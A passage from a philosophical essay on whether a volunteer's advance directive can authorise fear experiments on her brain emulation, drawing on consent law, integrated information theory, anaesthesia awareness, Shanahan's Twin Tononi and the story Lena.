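A patient's consent to having a tooth out still holds if an infection follows, but consent to a cleaning does not cover an extraction. Common-law courts similarly hold that if a doctor fails to explain the basic nature of an operation, the patient's apparent consent is void and the operation is a battery. A doctor who leaves out a side risk is liable only for negligence.

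Ines's mistake looks more like one about the act itself than one of the first kind. The laboratory might disagree, on the grounds that she agreed to experiments on an emulation and the suffering was an unwelcome result. But a farmer who lets her neighbour shoot at a scarecrow has not let him shoot a man standing there in its coat. If the emulation is conscious, the laboratory is frightening somebody, and Ines thought that nobody would be there.

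Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, offers a more precise test. He describes a woman whose religion forbids anyone to cut human skin deliberately. She agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking that it only involves a tube down her throat, and wakes to find that a surgeon has cut her open. Taylor holds that she never consented, although nobody deceived her. In his view, consent is conditional on the world being a certain way, and it fails if the person did not know a "deal-breaker", a fact about what she was agreeing to that would have made her refuse. Not knowing about a better alternative does not invalidate consent, so someone who agrees to date Jill, unaware that Jack was available, has still agreed to date Jill.

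Whether the emulation can suffer is a fact about what Ines agreed to. If knowing that it can suffer would have made her refuse, then on Taylor's account she did not consent to experiments on an emulation that suffers.

The philosopher Tom Dougherty, whose examples Taylor adapts, now holds that people give consent through outward behaviour, so their private intentions alone do not determine what they have consented to. According to Taylor, Dougherty would say that the woman did consent to the biopsy. By the same reasoning, Ines's unqualified words might cover an emulation that suffers. Taylor replies that Dougherty's answer confuses whether the woman consented with whether her doctor was to blame. Ines's laboratory would also have a weaker excuse than the doctor, since it knows why she volunteered and that experts disagree with her.

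Ines would have made her own decision even if IIT were false. Taylor imagines Seamus, a Scot who has seen raccoons only in cartoons and thinks they are the size of chipmunks. When he meets some ordinary ones in America, he calls the police to report monsters. Although his belief is false, the decision to call is entirely his own. But if a recruiter had hidden the evidence against IIT to get Ines's signature, the recruiter would have been directing her decision. Pugh (2020), in *The Practical Dimension of Autonomy*, thinks that autonomy also includes being able to pursue one's aims effectively, which requires some true beliefs. If Ines wants to help people with epilepsy without hurting anyone, a false belief about the emulation could defeat her aim.

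However, Ines may not have a false belief at all. On her illustrative figures, she thinks there is a 0.885 probability that an emulation on an ordinary server lacks experience like hers. A patient who knows that an operation fails one time in ten has made no mistake if it fails. Similarly, if Ines weighed the 0.115 probability that the emulation does have such experience and signed anyway, she was taking a risk, but if she rounded it down to zero, she was in much the same position as the woman with the biopsy.

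### Rational beliefs and religious refusals

Doctors do not usually require patients' beliefs to be correct before accepting their consent. In *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, Savulescu and Momeyer argue for a somewhat stricter standard, under which consent should rest on rational beliefs, although the choice itself need not be rational. Information is useful because it helps people form true beliefs, but someone who reasons badly may not form them however much information a doctor provides. They conclude that doctors should help patients reason as well as give them the facts.

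Savulescu and Momeyer use the example of Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse lifesaving blood transfusions. Bock (2012), in *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy*, estimates that roughly a thousand die each year as a result. He reports that Savulescu and Momeyer consider the Witnesses' beliefs unresponsive to evidence about the Bible's history, and inconsistent because Witnesses refuse blood but accept communion wine as the blood of Christ. Bock answers that Witnesses regard the wine only as a symbol. He also argues that an apparent inconsistency doesn't show that a belief system is irrational, since physicists treat light as both a wave and a particle.

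Bock would require only that patients be competent. He worries that any test of rationality would impose the dominant culture's beliefs on everyone else, and that few patients have tested their beliefs against opposing arguments. People can also reasonably defer to authorities they have grounds to trust. He makes an exception for religions that expel members for discussing their beliefs with outsiders.

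Ines would probably pass either test. Scientists developed her theory and have tested parts of it, and she would presumably become less confident if the results went against it. Savulescu and Momeyer would still want the laboratory to ask whether nine-tenths is a reasonable figure. If she had read only Tononi and Koch, the laboratory could introduce her to some of their critics.

But the case for deferring to a Jehovah's Witness is much weaker when the patient is the Witness's child. Doctors usually overrule the parents, and the state takes temporary custody so that the child can receive a transfusion. Bock agrees with this. The parents' beliefs are no less rational than when they refuse blood for themselves, but the harm would fall on someone else. Savulescu proposed that parents' choices should fit "a plausible conception of reality". Bock thinks this would disqualify most of the world's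 religions, and prefers a rule against harm that allows a range of beliefs and takes into account the risks to the child.

If the emulation is another person, Ines, like the parents, is deciding for someone else. The laboratory can respect her belief in IIT as it would a religious belief and still decline to risk that person's safety by relying on it.

Ines's permission also differs from a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood. A doctor can accept the refusal without an opinion about what God wants, because competent adults can refuse blood for any reason or none. But a laboratory acting on Ines's permission needs to judge whether the emulation can feel, since that determines whether the laboratory is hurting anyone.

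### What the laboratory should tell Ines about IIT

An honest disclosure would begin with the largest direct test of IIT. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. The study was an adversarial collaboration, meaning that supporters of the rival theories agreed beforehand which results would count against each one. The team showed images to 256 people and recorded their brain activity with MRI, magnetic sensors and electrodes inside the skull.

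The results supported two of IIT's predictions. Areas towards the back of the brain carried information about what people were seeing, and some of them stayed active for as long as the image remained. But IIT's supporters had also predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised with one another, and the team did not find this. The burst of activity that supporters of the workspace theory expected when an image disappeared was mostly missing too. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025) concludes that the results challenge core assumptions of both theories.

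The result is of limited use to Ines because nobody tested a computer, and a functionalist could accept every finding about the back of the brain. IIT could correctly identify which areas matter for consciousness but be wrong about why they matter.

The laboratory should also tell Ines that some scientists don't regard IIT as science. In 2023, after the first results from the collaboration came out, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. Critics and supporters were still exchanging papers about this in 2025. Critics often object that IIT implies some degree of consciousness almost everywhere. But the field has no agreed alternative. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a broader 2024 count of more than 200. If nobody can test IIT,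 it might still be true, but she would have little basis for being 90 percent confident in it.

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) are more sympathetic to IIT in *Integrated information theory*. They describe experiments inspired by the theory, in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its electrical response is. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia the response stays local and uniform, while in people who are awake it spreads and varies. Doctors have begun to use this measure to assess patients with brain injuries.

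Barrett and colleagues point out that these results fit a weak version of IIT equally well, and arguably some rival theories. Weak IIT uses integration to help explain consciousness in particular experimental settings, while strong IIT identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities in every physical system. Ines needs the strong version because the weak one has no implications for servers, but the best evidence does not favour the strong version over the weak one.

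The strong version also has a mathematical problem. To calculate Φ, a researcher needs the probabilities of a system's next state given only its present state. In the usual models of a brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formula gives no answer. Barrett and colleagues say nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. The figures researchers extract from brain recordings are proxies for Φ with no known margin of error.

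This affects Ines's 0.95 probability that an ordinary server lacks human-like experience if IIT is true. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether anyone can repair the formula, and think it would need rewriting in terms of continuous fields to fit modern physics. A repaired theory might have different implications for a server. They also find it hard to see how IIT could capture the capacity for suffering, which Ines most needs to know about.

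### The functionalist reply and the views of experts

Volunteers may find it persuasive that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that this comparison runs together three different relations between a machine and a brain:

- The machine externally simulates the brain if an observer interprets its numbers as, for example, the voltages of neurons.
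- It implements the brain's computation if its physical states change as the computation requires, for the whole range of possible inputs and disturbances and not just in one recorded run.
- It intrinsically realises the computation if, in addition, those states are real divisions within the machine that affect what it does, and not groupings that the observer chose.

In earlier work, Kanai and Ma treated two internal states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs after every possible sequence of inputs. By that standard, an enormous lookup table could match a brain, so their new version also compares what happens when someone interferes with the internal parts. If consciousness depends only on this kind of causal organisation, any machine with the same organisation as the brain also has the same properties relevant to consciousness.

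It is doubtful that this condition holds, and Kanai and Ma do not claim that present computers meet the standard. They conclude that anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious has to identify the structure it lacks. Ines can cite IIT's supporters, who say that a simulation lacks the brain's physical cause-effect structure. The paper therefore doesn't refute her, but she can no longer rely on the storm analogy.

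The laboratory could also show her a survey of what other people think. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. The median probability they gave that a computer system could in principle have experience was 90 percent. The median was 88 percent for brain simulations and 70 percent for machine learning systems. Respondents gave a median probability of only 15 percent that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation, largely because they expected other kinds of AI to arrive sooner.

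Ines's view is almost the opposite, although her 0.885 and their 88 percent are not strictly comparable. Someone could think that brain simulations can be conscious in principle and still doubt that one on an ordinary server would be. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously. Even so, Ines should know that she disagrees with most of a group that has thought about the question.

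She might reasonably become less confident. If she lowered her probability for IIT from 0.9 to 0.5 and kept her other figures, her probability that the emulation lacks human-like experience would be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.625. The chance that it has feelings much like hers would rise to 0.375. She might also keep her original figure, and the laboratory should not make her change it. But *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, which classifies 14 objections to digital consciousness, including IIT's, notes that digital consciousness still deserves attention as long as one gives it any credence.

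### Two comparisons from anaesthesia

Surgical patients already consent on the assumption that they will feel nothing, and occasionally they are wrong. In 2014, the Fifth National Audit Project found about one report of accidental awareness for every 19,600 general anaesthetics in hospitals in the United Kingdom and Ireland. The rate was about one in 8,000 when patients were given drugs that paralyse the muscles. Studies that question every patient afterwards find more cases, typically one or two per thousand.

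Some patients may be aware under general anaesthesia and later forget it. In an international study published in 2023, researchers used a cuff to keep the paralysing drug out of one forearm, then asked patients to squeeze a hand. Of 338 young adults who were supposed to be unconscious, 37 responded after doctors had inserted a breathing tube. Patients who respond in such tests usually remember nothing later. Similarly, if a laboratory deletes a run of an emulation after an experiment, the lack of later complaints is not evidence that the emulation felt nothing.

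A patient who has read that awareness is possible accepts a small risk of it, but she doesn't agree to surgery while awake. If the anaesthetist notices that she is conscious, the team won't treat the consent form as permission to continue. They will give her more anaesthetic, because her consent assumed that they would try to keep her unconscious. Ines's risk of 0.115 is also more than two thousand times the audit's figure, and she is not having an operation that she needs.

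Brain-dead organ donors are a closer match in one respect, because doctors are confident that they are not conscious. Yet their bodies may react to surgery. In a 1985 study of ten donors, systolic blood pressure rose by an average of 31 millimetres of mercury after the incision, and heart rate by 23 beats a minute. The usual explanation is that spinal reflexes cause this without any feeling. In 2000 the anaesthetists Peter Young and Basil Matta argued in an *Anaesthesia* editorial that donors should have sedation and pain relief anyway. Opponents replied that this would imply that donors might not be dead, and could frighten families out of agreeing to donation.

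People who disagree about whether an organ donor can feel pain could still accept that anaesthetic drugs are inexpensive and do not prevent the donation. A laboratory could take a similar precaution by simulating the effects of an anaesthetic whenever an experiment doesn't need the emulation to be awake. A functionalist would expect this to prevent suffering, and a supporter of IIT would lose almost nothing. But it can't be used in an experiment on fear, which requires the emulation to react as a frightened person would.

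### Conditional and unconditional directives

Ines would not resolve her uncertainty by adding "These permissions apply only if IIT is true" to the directive, because the truth of IIT is the wrong condition. If IIT is false, the laboratory would have no permission from her, even if the emulation feels nothing for some other reason. If IIT is true, the permissions would still apply on brain-like hardware, where IIT implies that the emulation might feel a great deal.

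A condition about experience is better, but she would have to word it carefully. The condition "only if the emulation has no experience" might not be met even if she is right about everything, because IIT allows for tiny amounts of experience in the server. She probably means something like "only if nothing in the machine can suffer".

With that wording, the directive permits the laboratory to frighten the emulation only if it cannot suffer. The laboratory can't tell whether this condition is met, and the emulation's screams during the experiment would not show whether it can suffer.

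The question may stay open for a long time. In *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, McClelland (2024) argues that scientists cannot currently justify a verdict either way, even on an AI with every proposed marker of consciousness. What they know about consciousness comes from studying living organisms, and no theory explains why a given process should be accompanied by experience. Evidence from organisms therefore can't show whether the same process would be enough for consciousness in a machine. McClelland thinks there is no real evidence on the point, rather than evenly balanced evidence. If he is right, 0.885 is no more than a guess.

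Relying on probable permission is more reasonable when a mistake is easy to put right. People borrow a neighbour's ladder when they are fairly sure he said yes, because they can apologise and return it if he didn't. The laboratory might likewise argue that the condition is probably true and that probable permission is enough, but it could not make amends so easily if it turned out to have terrified someone for three days.

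Ines could instead set a condition that people can check, such as an independent panel putting the chance of suffering below 1 percent. A laboratory could apply that condition, although a panel that resembled Caviola and Saad's respondents would be unlikely to give so low an estimate. But the directive would no longer be purely conditional, because it would give permission even if the panel was wrong and the emulation suffered. Ines would have to accept that risk when she signed.

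Ines would accept all of them by signing an unconditional directive. Her reason for signing the original directive, that the emulation almost certainly can't suffer, does not support doing so. She would need another reason, perhaps that the research matters enough to justify the suffering. People do sometimes agree to this sort of thing for themselves. Some patients, for example, agree beforehand to stay awake during brain surgery so that the surgeon can check their speech.

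To sign such a directive properly, Ines would have to consider seriously that the emulation may suffer. The laboratory could ask her to suppose that IIT is wrong, describe what it plans to do on the second afternoon, and ask whether she would still allow it. If she answers that it won't be like that because programs can't feel, she has not considered the question. She can answer it without giving up IIT, just as people can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. It is also unclear whether anyone can imagine such an experience well enough.

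The conditional reading of Ines's actual directive is more plausible, since her reason for signing makes sense only if the emulation can't suffer. It is also safer. If the laboratory wrongly reads the directive as conditional, it would forgo some experiments, but if it wrongly reads it as unconditional, it could hurt someone without permission. After a destructive scan, only the emulation could report what she had in mind, and although it would remember signing, it would have a strong interest in the answer. The laboratory would do better to ask Ines which she means before the scan.

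## What an emulation's refusal shows and whom it binds

If nobody asks her, the emulation may raise the subject itself by telling the laboratory to stop. Its position would be strange, because it would wake up agreeing with a theory that implies it feels almost nothing.

### Twin Tononi

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan (2015) imagines Giulio Tononi himself in much the same position. He adapts a thought experiment, popularised by David Chalmers, in which electronic parts gradually replace the neurons in someone's brain. In Shanahan's version, microscopic robots pick up the signals arriving at a neuron and transmit them to an outside computer. The computer works out how the neuron would have responded, and the robots pass that response to the neuron's neighbours. Once the computer is simulating the neurons at both ends of a connection,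 it simulates the connection too. By the end, the physical feedback loops that IIT requires are gone. Shanahan adds this detail because a brain rebuilt in silicon, neuron by neuron, might have kept them.

The patient behaves normally throughout. His consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade gradually or persist. Functionalists expect it to persist. Shanahan thinks Tononi and Koch are committed to gradual fading, although they also allow for sudden changes, such as one mind splitting in two as the connections between the brain's hemispheres weaken. In either case, IIT implies that very little consciousness is left once the computer has taken over.

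The patient in Shanahan's story is Tononi, and nobody has told him about the procedure. The resulting Twin Tononi still defends IIT and insists that he is conscious. Researchers then scan his head and show him that his biological neurons are inactive and that a computer is producing everything he says.

Shanahan gives Twin Tononi three options. He could refuse to believe the scan, but the scan is accurate, and it would not be to his credit if no evidence could persuade him. He could accept that he is not conscious, but this seems very unlikely. His paper with Koch starts from the claim that his own consciousness is the one fact he is absolutely certain of, and whatever led the biological Tononi to write that has an exact counterpart in the computer. Or he could give up his objection to functionalism, as Shanahan expects. Anyone who still accepted that objection would then have to tell Twin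 Tononi that he was wrong about being conscious.

Shanahan does not consider a fourth possibility, that Twin Tononi keeps IIT and concludes that the computer does form a large complex. Tononi and Koch only suspected that it would not. Ines's illustrative figures show how her emulation might weigh these explanations. She gave IIT a probability of 0.9, and gave an ordinary server a 0.05 chance of human-like experience if IIT is true and 0.7 if it is false. An emulation certain of its own experience would compare 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 with 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so its probability for IIT should fall to 0.045 ÷ 0.115, or about 0.39. It would no longer hold the belief that led Ines to sign the directive, though it would remember signing it.

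### The offer of $10,000

Shanahan next supposes that a switch can turn Tononi's biological neurons back on, with everything the simulated ones have learned. Researchers turn him into Twin Tononi without telling him, torture him and switch him back. When he complains, they explain that he was only a simulation. He can still accept IIT by saying that he must have felt nothing, but that the false memory of pain is horrible enough.

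As an apology, the researchers offer him $10,000 to go through it again, and this time they will erase the memory before they switch him back. If IIT is right about the computer, he will feel no pain and remember none, so this is easy money. Shanahan predicts that nobody would accept, however strongly they believed the theory or needed the money.

This is a guess about people, and some might refuse for reasons that have little to do with consciousness. Twin Tononi might refuse because he still has Tononi's body, which can be injured. Fear also doesn't always follow belief, and some people won't step onto a glass floor even when they know it will hold them.

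A similar offer to Ines would be a cleaner test, because her emulation has no body to injure. Suppose the laboratory could move her into the server, torture her for an afternoon and return her with no memory of it. By her own figures, she would face a 0.115 chance of real torture. She could refuse and still think IIT very probably true, so her refusal would show only that she isn't certain, which she already admits.

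The refusal would reveal more when compared with her directive, which lets strangers frighten or hurt the emulation at the same odds. If she would not take the risk herself, her confidence in IIT does not fully explain why she signed. She may think that epilepsy research is worth the risk and $10,000 is not, and the laboratory could check this by offering to fund the research instead. If she still refused, the most likely explanation is that she expects somebody else to suffer if she is wrong, in which case she has no authority to accept the risk.

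### Why a protest is weak evidence

Supporters of IIT can reply that Twin Tononi would protest whether or not he was conscious. Tononi and colleagues hold that any traces of experience in a computer would be the same whatever it was simulating. By this reasoning, Ines's emulation objects to pain because Ines would, and its objection is not evidence about whether the transistors have any experience.

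Tononi and Koch accept that behaviour is a good first guide to consciousness in creatures that evolved by natural selection. It can mislead even there, since a sleepwalker may talk without experiencing anything, while someone lying motionless may be having a vivid dream. They conclude that no conversation could settle whether a machine is conscious.

Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, show that for certain computations, two systems can have the same number of internal states and move through them in the same order, although one has a Φ above zero and the other has a Φ of zero. The systems differ mathematically only in which pattern of ones and zeros represents which state. Hanson and Walker count this against IIT, since it is hard to see why relabelling the states should remove an experience. But if IIT is right,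 we could not tell which of two such systems was conscious from anything they said.

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a faithful emulation of Ines would refuse a fear experiment with a probability of 0.8 whether or not it has experience. A refusal then leaves the laboratory's estimated probability that it has experience at 0.115. Agreement would also leave it at 0.115, because the emulation would agree with a probability of 0.2 in either case. Similarly, a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would sound enthusiastic whether or not it felt anything, so its enthusiasm would not be evidence of experience.

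An operator therefore cannot record "the subject agreed" when the emulation says yes and "expected output" when it says no. If the emulation's words express decisions, its refusals are decisions too. If they don't, its agreement adds nothing to the directive, and the laboratory is relying on Ines's permission alone.

The emulation's words could be good evidence that the software works. Before the first run, the laboratory may doubt that the scan captured enough of Ines's brain. A lucid answer would reduce that doubt, and anyone who takes functionalism seriously should then think it more likely that the emulation has experiences. But "go ahead" would be just as good evidence of this as "stop", as long as it sounded like her.

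Shanahan objects that the IIT reply undermines people's claims too. He imagines a machine that measures its own Φ and reports the result, and points out that a digital replica would correctly report that it was not conscious. But Tononi did not discover that he was conscious by measuring his brain's Φ. Φ plays no part in producing what either he or his twin says about being conscious, so it is hard to see why Tononi's claim is better justified. Shanahan admits that functionalists have a similar problem, because people do not inspect their own functional organisation either.

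Bostrom and Shulman (2023) use the point against IIT in particular. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* holds that a plausible theory of consciousness should help explain why people talk about consciousness, and it rejects IIT because IIT allows a system to have any amount of consciousness regardless of its psychology. If this objection is right, the laboratory should take the emulation's protest about as seriously as it would take Ines's. The 0.115 figure already partly reflects this possibility, because Ines gives IIT a one-in-ten chance of being false.

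Shanahan thinks people will have to decide how to treat such machines after meeting them, by talking to them at length and examining how they work. That is sensible advice for a society, but a technician whose newly started emulation is frightened has to decide sooner.

### Refusing as a way of withdrawing permission

When Ines tells her dentist to stop drilling, he stops because she has withdrawn her permission, not because her words are evidence that she is conscious. Whether an emulation's refusal also withdraws permission depends on whether the emulation has claims and understands what it is refusing. If it does, its refusal can bind the operator without proving either. An operator is therefore mistaken to argue that a refusal isn't binding because it is no evidence of experience.

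The operator could argue instead that there is nobody to withdraw consent. Tononi and colleagues compare a person who raises a hand after deciding to ask a question with a person in deep sleep whose hand goes up because some neurons in the spinal cord happen to fire. Nobody should count the sleeper's raised hand as a vote in a meeting. Integrated information theory (IIT) implies that the emulation's refusal is like the sleeper's raised hand, but it implies the same about the emulation's agreement.

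The operator doesn't know whether IIT is right, and a refusal raises the risk of overriding somebody's objection even though it is not evidence of experience. Ines's figures give a 0.29 probability that the emulation has claims, allowing for the possibility that moral status does not require experience. If the laboratory thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the emulation would refuse, and goes ahead without asking, the chance that it is overriding somebody's objection is 0.29 × 0.8, or about 0.23. If the emulation refuses and the laboratory goes ahead anyway, the chance is 0.29. If the emulation freely agrees, knowing what the experiment involves, the chance is close to zero. The laboratory therefore has a good reason to seek the emulation's agreement, but only if it is prepared to accept a refusal.

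*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* goes further and holds that a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests. It also assumes that taking an undue moral risk can be wrong even if nobody is harmed. For example, driving blindfolded past a school is wrong even if all the children are indoors. A chance of 0.29 is not negligible, so a laboratory that ignored the refusal could be acting wrongly even if IIT later proved true.

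### Miguel Acevedo's copies

A laboratory that promised to respect every refusal would still control when the emulation could speak and what it remembered. *Lena* (2021), a short story by qntm (the British writer Sam Hughes), imagines how people might use that control. Its title refers to a photograph of the model Lena Forsén that engineers used for decades to test image-processing software. The story is written as an encyclopaedia article about MMAcevedo, the first scan of a human brain to run without quickly crashing. Researchers made the scan in 2031 from the living brain of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate.

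Most operators in the story want the scan to work for them. Acevedo had his brain scanned before people understood the dangers, so each copy wakes up cheerful and keen to help, whereas most later uploads wake up confused and then panic. The operators find by trial and error that a copy cooperates best if they tell it that it is the second quarter of 2033. A copy becomes reluctant to work if it learns that the biological Acevedo has died, so they generally say that he is alive and supports the research.

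The copies' cooperation is not informed consent, because the operators lie about the facts most likely to change their minds. Bostrom and Shulman warn that exact copies would let people find a mind's psychological weaknesses by experiment and then exploit them in every copy. They also worry that copies of one unusually compliant person could become an enormous exploited underclass. The operators would not have to alter anyone to do this. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, raises the possibility that digital workers would live much like slaves and that selection would favour those who liked it.

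### Pausing, restarting and editing

The simplest way to avoid a refusal is to pause the run before anyone hears it. Sandberg told Gizmodo that emulations might have rights but be unable to express their wishes. An earlier work of fiction, *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (LoadBear, 2015), suggests a remedy. Its narrator is an emulated man whose copies let strangers run him on certain conditions, including uncensored contact with at least one outside body from a list that includes the government of Canada. Ines's emulation could similarly have a communication line to an independent agent that the laboratory could not cut. If technicians paused the emulation before asking about an experiment, the pause would not count as agreement, and they would have to ask when they resumed it.

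An operator could also restart the scan after each refusal until the emulation agreed. If each run had an independent one-in-fifty chance of agreement, a hundred runs would have about an 87 percent chance of producing at least one. Runs that start from the same state and hear the same words might all give the same answer, so the operator would have to vary the wording, the time of day or the technician until something made Ines say yes.

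If forty-nine runs of Ines refuse and the fiftieth agrees, the fiftieth probably agreed because of how the operator asked, since all fifty began with the same values and the same past. It might still have consented. The only person out of fifty to join a drug trial has still volunteered, though that person may have agreed because their values and life differ from those of the people who declined. The operator ought to tell the fiftieth run that the others refused and why, and then see whether it still agrees. An operator who kept restarting the emulation until it agreed may be reluctant to do this.

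LoadBear treats rolling a copy back to an earlier state as much the same as deleting it, and requires the copy's consent first. If that is right, the operator also wronged the forty-nine people it rolled back in order to get permission from one.

Editing the emulation so that it agreed would be worse. Tononi and colleagues describe someone who is about to make a decision when another person uses an intense magnetic field to make the relevant neurons "decide". They deny that the result expresses the person's own free will. A supporter of IIT therefore has reason to reject edited consent from an emulation on brain-like hardware, which the theory allows could be conscious.

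It can be harder to tell such an edit from a repair. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes Emma, a fictional emulation that a company bases on brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She cannot think coherently at first, so the company adjusts her by trial and error until she can. Engineers who have spent months correcting slurred speech and false memories might start to see a refusal as another fault. They could guard against this by deciding in advance what counts as a fault, using criteria that don't include whether the emulation cooperates.

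LoadBear allows an edit only if the copy agrees or a recognised third party confirms that it is necessary. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a digital mind see the effects of a change and veto it. For Ines's emulation, this should be the state saved just before the edit, because it remembers refusing, while the original scan remembers only the directive.

### When runs disagree

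If thirty-nine of Ines's forty runs agree to an experiment and one refuses, the laboratory can go ahead with the thirty-nine, but they can't consent for the fortieth, even though they shared all its memories until last month. A majority vote would also be easy to rig, since the laboratory could start more copies of a run that agreed. Bostrom and Shulman see the same danger in elections. If anyone could mass-produce minds that supported a cause, a society would have to either regulate copying or change the rule of one person, one vote.

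Some decisions affect every run, such as whether to publish the scan or sell the story of Ines's marriage. Bostrom and Shulman think closely related copies may share rights and responsibilities, for instance over intellectual property or reputation, but they do not say how the copies should settle a disagreement. It seems reasonable to let one run block a disclosure at least temporarily, because the others could still publish later but nobody could take the information back.

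A run that starts tomorrow from the original scan will not remember today's refusal. If it is a different person from the run that refused, it has not refused anything. If it is the same person, it is like a patient who turned down an operation and then forgot. Her doctors should tell her what she said, ask again, and not operate before she answers. In both cases, the new run can decide for itself, and it may agree to take part.

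The earlier refusal still limits what the laboratory may do before the new run can answer. The directive was the natural guide when only Ines had expressed any wishes, but a run that has been through the experiment knows more about it than she did. If researchers want to start a run in the middle of a seizure, when it cannot answer, and a previous run woke from such a seizure and begged them never to do it again, they should give that plea more weight than the directive. Forty such pleas from runs with the same starting state and the same treatment would be closer to one opinion recorded forty times than to forty independent opinions.

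Existing runs also cannot agree to an experiment on behalf of later ones. In LoadBear's story, all the running copies have accepted the conditions for running him. A new copy remembers nothing after the man's death, so it has not accepted them, but it is told from a prepared script that they are already in force. According to the FAQ, a new copy would keep its side of the bargain because cooperating helps it stay running and protects the copies' reputation for keeping their word. Those are good reasons for the copy to agree, but they do not show that it already has.

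### When the original changes her mind

In *Lena*, Acevedo or an organisation he founded approves each of the more than eighty official duplicates of his scan made until 2049. Then it emerges that other people have been sharing the scan and experimenting on it without permission. He tries to stop them, but American courts rule that he has no right to control how others use it. Towards the end of his life, he calls the upload his greatest mistake and wants every copy deleted.

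If Ines survived her scan and revoked the directive, the laboratory could no longer rely on any permission she had given to start new runs or to use her likeness and secrets. If the emulation had no claims of its own, her permission would be the only one the laboratory needed, so the experiments would have to stop.

But if a run had claims and wanted to continue, Ines could not withdraw its consent, just as she could not have given it. The laboratory could continue experiments the run had agreed to, as long as they exposed nothing still private to her.

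The laboratory would not know whether the run had claims. It could act cautiously by doing only the experiments that both Ines and the run accepted, while keeping the run going in decent conditions. The run might fairly complain that this gave another woman a veto over its life, particularly if it still wanted to help people with epilepsy. That would be a real drawback, but the laboratory could resume an experiment later, whereas it could not bring the run back if it deleted the run and its saved states to satisfy Ines.

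The run's agreement might also depend on not knowing that Ines had changed her mind. Acevedo's copies are cheerful because each one wakes up with the outlook he had in 2031, while the original Acevedo has spent decades learning what people do with uploads. Ines might also have learned something since the scan that would change the run's mind. The laboratory would have to tell each run that she had revoked the directive, explain why, and ask it again.

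## Whether consent can be made irrevocable

A laboratory that has to keep asking for consent might prefer volunteers who give up the right to change their minds. Suppose it persuades Ines, before the scan, to add a fifth permission: "If my emulation objects, carry on." Her directive would then be self-binding, like Ulysses' order that his crew ignore his pleas to be untied, and the laboratory could claim that she had overruled every later refusal in advance.

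### Reasons for binding oneself

Ulysses could hear the Sirens and live only if his crew ignored him while the song lasted. Psychiatric patients can have an equally good reason to want their later refusals ignored. A woman with bipolar disorder may know from earlier episodes that when she is manic she will feel better than ever, refuse medication and spend her savings before the law lets her doctors step in. While she is well, she can ask them to admit her to hospital at the first signs of mania, whatever she says then. In 2021 Tania Gergel and colleagues published an analysis of comments from several hundred people with bipolar disorder in Britain. About four-fifths endorsed directives of this kind, mostly because their thinking became distorted when they were ill.

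Defenders of these directives usually attach strict conditions. The patient must have capacity when she signs and must have lost it by the time anyone overrides her. Some defenders would let doctors act slightly earlier, because her money may be gone by the time she fails a formal test. It helps if she has been through an episode before and can describe its early signs. The treatment must be for her own good and last a limited time, and someone independent must check that her condition is the one she described. Once she is well, she can cancel the directive.

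Ines had capacity when she signed, but her directive meets hardly any of the other conditions, even with the fifth permission. A working emulation has not lost capacity. Ines has never been an emulation, so she can't describe being one from experience. The experiments are meant to help people with epilepsy, not her, and they have no end date. A damaged run might meet the condition about lost capacity, but it still would not benefit from being frightened.

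Dowie describes Margo's directive as a Ulysses contract and bases its authority on the agreement between doctors and their patients. To show that enforcing the contract could be kind, she imagines Margo screaming all day from terrifying delusions, so that letting her die would spare her further suffering. Ines's directive, by contrast, would permit people to cause such suffering. Dowie also accepts that a contract may not bind someone who didn't enter it, but answers that Margo keeps the same body and the same social and legal identity. An emulation would not have Ines's body and might not have her legal identity.

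A supporter of IIT might instead defend the fifth permission by comparing Ines to the psychiatric patient. The patient discounts her later refusal because it will come from mania, and Ines discounts the emulation's because, according to IIT, it will come from a program that isn't conscious. But doctors can check whether a patient is manic, and there is not yet a way to test whether IIT is right about a server. The permission would also be unnecessary if IIT is right, because there would be nobody to refuse.

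People sometimes bind a later self who will be competent to decide. A gambler can join a casino's exclusion list, and the staff will turn her away next month however calmly she argues. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and expects his ideals to fade. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. When he asks in middle age, she may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that the young man no longer exists.

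A laboratory could say the same about a promise to Ines, particularly once she was dead. But the nobleman loses land and the gambler loses an evening at the casino, and neither has to put up with other people interfering with their body or mind. If the wife had promised to have her husband whipped whenever he said something conservative, his objection would matter much more than her promise.

### When a patient resists

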